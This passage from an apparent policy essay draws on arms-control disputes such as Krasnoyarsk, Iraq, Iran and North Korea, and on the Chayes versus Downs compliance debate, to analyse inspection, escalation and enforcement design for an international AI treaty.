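A step can burden the accused much more than the accuser, or the reverse. Forty-five states could question Russia about Alexei Navalny at little risk to themselves. A state that requests a challenge inspection risks its reputation, which helps to explain why no state has requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even so, six of the eight detailed proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections.

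*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* removes part of this difficulty. Under that draft, the Executive Council can propose an inspection based on its own analysts' work, so no government has to make the accusation, though the whole council must still agree.

Inspections that happen automatically avoid the problem. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59, while the 2015 Iran deal scored 49 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The researchers chose each feature's weight, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. Agreements among many states had weaker verification than those between two rivals, even for equally dangerous weapons.

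Wan and colleagues recommend prioritizing deep access and automatic triggers, but expect the triggers to be easier to secure in an AI agreement than the access. With triggers but not deep access, inspectors would arrive without anyone having to accuse State A, but they might not see enough to tell whether it was cheating.

The accused state can also retaliate against a mild step by reducing access, as Iran did after several resolutions. A treaty body can limit this by making the most valuable access compulsory from the start.

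### Whether the breach could advance meanwhile

Patience worked in one dispute between much stronger opponents. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. American officials raised the matter in 1983 and pressed it for more than six years. The Soviet Union first said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

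The United States could wait because the delay did little military harm. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the radar was unsuitable for guiding missile defences and could not have contributed meaningfully to the defence of Soviet territory.

Waiting was more dangerous where a real breach was under way. North Korea's reactor made plutonium throughout the inquiry, Syria's forces carried out more attacks, and Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium grew. Iraq had no nuclear programme to advance, and inspectors would have made it hard to start one. Waiting was therefore safest in Iraq, although the governments that invaded believed the opposite.

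A slow inquiry is much easier to accept if the suspected activity has stopped. Iran's suspension of enrichment in 2003 and North Korea's freeze in 1994 both gained time this way. A halt is more urgent with AI, because a forbidden run could finish long before a dispute process like the one in the Iran deal did.

A finished model is also harder to recover than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and take it to another country, but if State A hands over a model, they cannot be sure that the state has kept no copy. Ordering a halt is therefore most useful before training ends, when the evidence is likely to be weakest. The order would not stop training on a cluster that nobody has found.

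### Whether the last step was credible

In 1961, Iklé asked what should follow the detection of a violation. He doubted that returning to the old situation would deter a cheat, who could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". According to Roberts, Iklé thought deterrence required visible readiness to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race.

Injured states may decline to do either. Iklé expected that they would often protect a promising long-term policy instead of responding to a violation that had already happened. In the North Korean case the United States wanted to avoid a war, and in the Iranian case the Europeans wanted to save the deal.

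In AI, even restoring the situation before the breach may be impossible, because State A may have kept a forbidden model. Other states can build a similar model, which might spread the danger the treaty was meant to prevent, or they can try to make State A regret the breach.

Threats failed for different reasons. Syria could count on Russia's veto, North Korea could do great harm to its enemies in response to any attack, and Iraq could not remove the threat against it by cooperating.

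Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compared disputes over German disarmament after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. They concluded that unequal stakes may matter most, since violators usually cared more about keeping their weapons than other governments cared about stopping them. Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended in a peaceful return to compliance, and even there a change of leadership in Moscow helped.

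Roberts likewise found few cases, as of 2001, in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Syria has since followed the same pattern, as its cooperation improved only after Assad fell. A treaty body may therefore be unable to bring a determined government back into compliance and may have to wait for a new one.

AI could make the stakes more equal across countries. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, which did not threaten them directly. A government that believes an uncontrolled AI could harm everybody has a reason to care about a training run on the other side of the world. But a government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage also has more to gain from cheating. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and the answer might change as models improve.

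### Who controlled the last step

The steps between asking questions and attacking were the easiest to block. Investigators could usually ask questions without a great power's permission, and a state with enough military strength could attack without anyone's. But Russia protected Syria from sanctions, and the prospect of a Chinese veto weakened the measures Washington proposed against North Korea. The draft superintelligence treaty has the same problem, because a single veto can stop an inspection but not an attack.

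Snapback closed the gap for Iran by letting a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. But it depended on an agreement that the United States could leave and did, even though the deal had the fourth-highest verification score of the agreements that Wan and colleagues compared.

Koch and colleagues argue that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce. The one success among the cases they studied was also the only purely bilateral dispute, and they doubt that America's allies would have insisted for six years that the radar be removed. This matters for AI because an agreement without both the United States and China would achieve little. In the US–Soviet agreements, each side studied its own evidence and decided for itself whether the other had cheated. The two sides discussed their doubts in a joint commission, and either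 could withdraw if talks failed.

A bilateral arrangement needs no neutral judge and gives neither side a veto over the other's response. It also gives smaller states no say and offers few steps between failed talks and the end of the treaty. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States added a step by linking the radar to progress on future agreements, which the Soviet Union also wanted. Washington and Beijing would each need to be able to withhold something the other wants.

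### Confusion or cheating

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately. Governments can refuse terms that do not suit them, and once a treaty is in force, their officials tend to follow it because reopening every decision takes time and effort. When states do fall short, the usual reasons are unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time that large changes take.

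Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures, and sanctions would not have given them that help.

Chayes and Chayes also explain how consultation can deal with a deliberate cheat. A state under suspicion has to give reasons for its conduct, and other governments can test each one. This clears up honest mistakes and real ambiguities. A cheat eventually runs out of excuses and must either comply or defy the rule openly, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. They cite Krasnoyarsk as an example. On this view, the early steps of a response ladder gather information and also put pressure on a violator.

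Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that a good record may show only that the treaties were easy to comply with. They imagine a school official who hears orchestras from two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so the official concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

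They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent, and the only penalty for cheating is to suspend cooperation. Suspending it for two periods is enough to protect an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent suspension can protect a cut of at most about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. A deeper agreement would need a harsher penalty than a return to the old tariffs, so the model makes Iklé's doubt precise.

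The history of arms control both supports and complicates this argument. The first US–Soviet limit on nuclear missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building, so it required little enforcement. Later treaties made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts were less deep than they look, because the Soviet Union had changed so much that it no longer wanted the old arsenal. They also concede that new technology, prices, ideas and political change have done more for cooperation than dispute procedures and enforcement combined.

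Both papers discuss oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 an international body limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. The limits had little effect, because nobody could easily check whether ships obeyed them. In 1978 the body began to require separate ballast tanks that keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could check the equipment. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

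The two explanations depend on each other, since the visibility of the violation is what let officials use the penalty. The draft superintelligence treaty's ban on undeclared clusters works much like the rule on ballast tanks, because both regulate equipment that inspectors can recognise.

Chayes and Chayes explain some parts of the four disputes well. It was unclear whether Iran had to declare Natanz when it began building it, Iraq had an arguable case about the range of its missiles, and Syria's new government did not know everything its predecessor had hidden. But the central questions concerned secret weapons that governments badly wanted to keep, or that others thought they had, and Downs and colleagues explain those better.

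Red lines on AI could differ in how much they require states to give up. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons may require little of governments that want to keep that decision for themselves, and consultation might be enough to maintain it. A halt to the development of more capable AI would require states to give up something many of them want very much. Negotiators should not assume that methods that work for the first kind of agreement would be enough to enforce the second.

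### How each side could exploit a ladder

If the ladder of responses is published, a state that wants to cheat can see how much suspicion it can safely attract. For example, if the treaty body inspects once it is 25 percent confident that a breach has occurred, State A could use several small buildings and a plausible mining company to keep that estimate at 20 percent.

States have tested limits like this before. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the Soviet Union placed some earlier radars up to 400 kilometres from its border to see how the United States would react. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet decision to build a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States also tested limits by covering missile silos during construction, although it had promised not to obstruct Soviet satellites.

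Keeping the thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but states would then suspect the treaty body of changing them to suit its friends. Random inspections are a better answer. If inspectors visit one in ten of the sites below the threshold each year and detect 80 percent of breaches, a cheat that always stays below the threshold has an 8 percent chance of being caught each year, or 34 percent over five years. Inspections at that rate would threaten a long programme but do little to stop a short run. A treaty can also set its legal limit well below the dangerous level, as the draft superintelligence treaty does, so that a state operating near the limit does less harm.

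A suspect can also use consultations to gain time without breaking any procedural rule. It can answer every letter by the deadline, ask questions in return and offer further talks, as Russia did over Navalny and North Korea did over the waste sites.

The accuser can misuse challenge inspections too. The draft treaty allows 20 a year in one country. At 3 units each, the figure from the earlier model, these would impose a burden of 60 units, more than a wrongful sanction, even if they proved nothing. Many weak requests would also occupy inspectors who might have found a real breach elsewhere.

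### Remedies and their side effects

Deadlines help only if they are set for access, because a state can meet a deadline for a reply without letting inspectors in. A state facing a deadline for access must either grant it or clearly refuse. The treaty body needs deadlines too, since it took longer than the accused state in several of the disputes. A useful compromise would be to give State A more time for talks as long as inspectors can confirm that the suspected chips are off. An innocent state with a real scheduling problem could accept this, and a cheating state would gain much less from the delay.

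World trade law shows how to stop one party from blocking a decision. Under the old rules, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization, created in 1995, set time limits and made rulings take effect unless every member agreed to reject them. Downs and colleagues think states would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that period without such protection.

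The system still had a weak point because appointments to the WTO's appeals body required consensus. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments that the body could no longer hear new cases. An AI treaty would have to remove the veto at every stage, including the choice of inspectors. The draft superintelligence treaty lets the inspected state approve the team, so its lists of previously accepted inspectors would have to be long enough to prevent a boycott.

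Automatic escalation after a refusal is sensible if it leads to another way of gathering information. If State A refuses to open a naval base, the treaty body could immediately put a meter on the power line outside and impose a fixed penalty for the refusal. It should not automatically find a breach, because a refusal at such a site is weak evidence of one. The American position on Iraq, which treated any failure to comply as proof of an intention not to disarm, shows the risk of inferring too much from a refusal.

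Measures that rest on suspicion should expire unless the treaty body finds new evidence. Otherwise governments can renew a temporary halt until it becomes a punishment. But a simple expiry date would reward a suspected state for keeping inspectors out until the measure lapsed. The countdown should therefore pause while a state refuses access, provided it has been offered an inspection that protects its legitimate secrets. The right to impose sanctions should be treated differently, because its approaching expiry hurried the Europeans into using snapback against Iran.

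Limits on inspection requests should apply mainly to the accuser. A cap on inspections in the accused country lets a cheat hide behind decoys, whereas a quota for each accuser makes accusers choose their best leads. Allies could still combine their quotas. If forty members each had three requests a year, the other 39 could make 117 requests against one country. A treaty might therefore also need a high overall cap, with an exception for strong new evidence. To avoid discouraging honest requests, the treaty body could return a request to the accuser's quota if the evidence was reasonable, even when inspectors found nothing.

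### A small and famous sample

Four disputes are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. They also influenced one another, since American analysts' mistakes about Iraq in 1991 affected their judgement in 2002. All four suspects were much weaker than the United States, which led much of the pressure on them. The suspect in an AI dispute might well be the United States or China, so Krasnoyarsk may be a better guide than any of the four.

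Historians also hear more about disputes that went wrong. Suppose a treaty body has a hundred doubts about compliance and settles ninety through private letters. If four of the other ten become international crises, a study of those four could conclude that consultation never works. Podvig and Woolf write that the US–Soviet and US–Russian commissions resolved numerous technical issues. They also write that the two sides settled a dispute from the 2000s over a new Russian missile with several warheads, but not a later one over a Russian cruise missile. They think political commitment to arms control made more difference than technical evidence.

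The record also omits violations that nobody noticed. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. Famous cases can therefore make early steps look worse than they are, because they leave out doubts those steps settled, or better than they are, because they leave out violations those steps never addressed.

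Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample might be skewed because every case in it involved a violation, but they answer that arms-control agreements without violations are very rare. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone can measure compliance in general. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

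An AI treaty body could leave a better record by publishing each year, without naming states, how many doubts it raised, at which step each one ended, and how many closed cases it later reopened.
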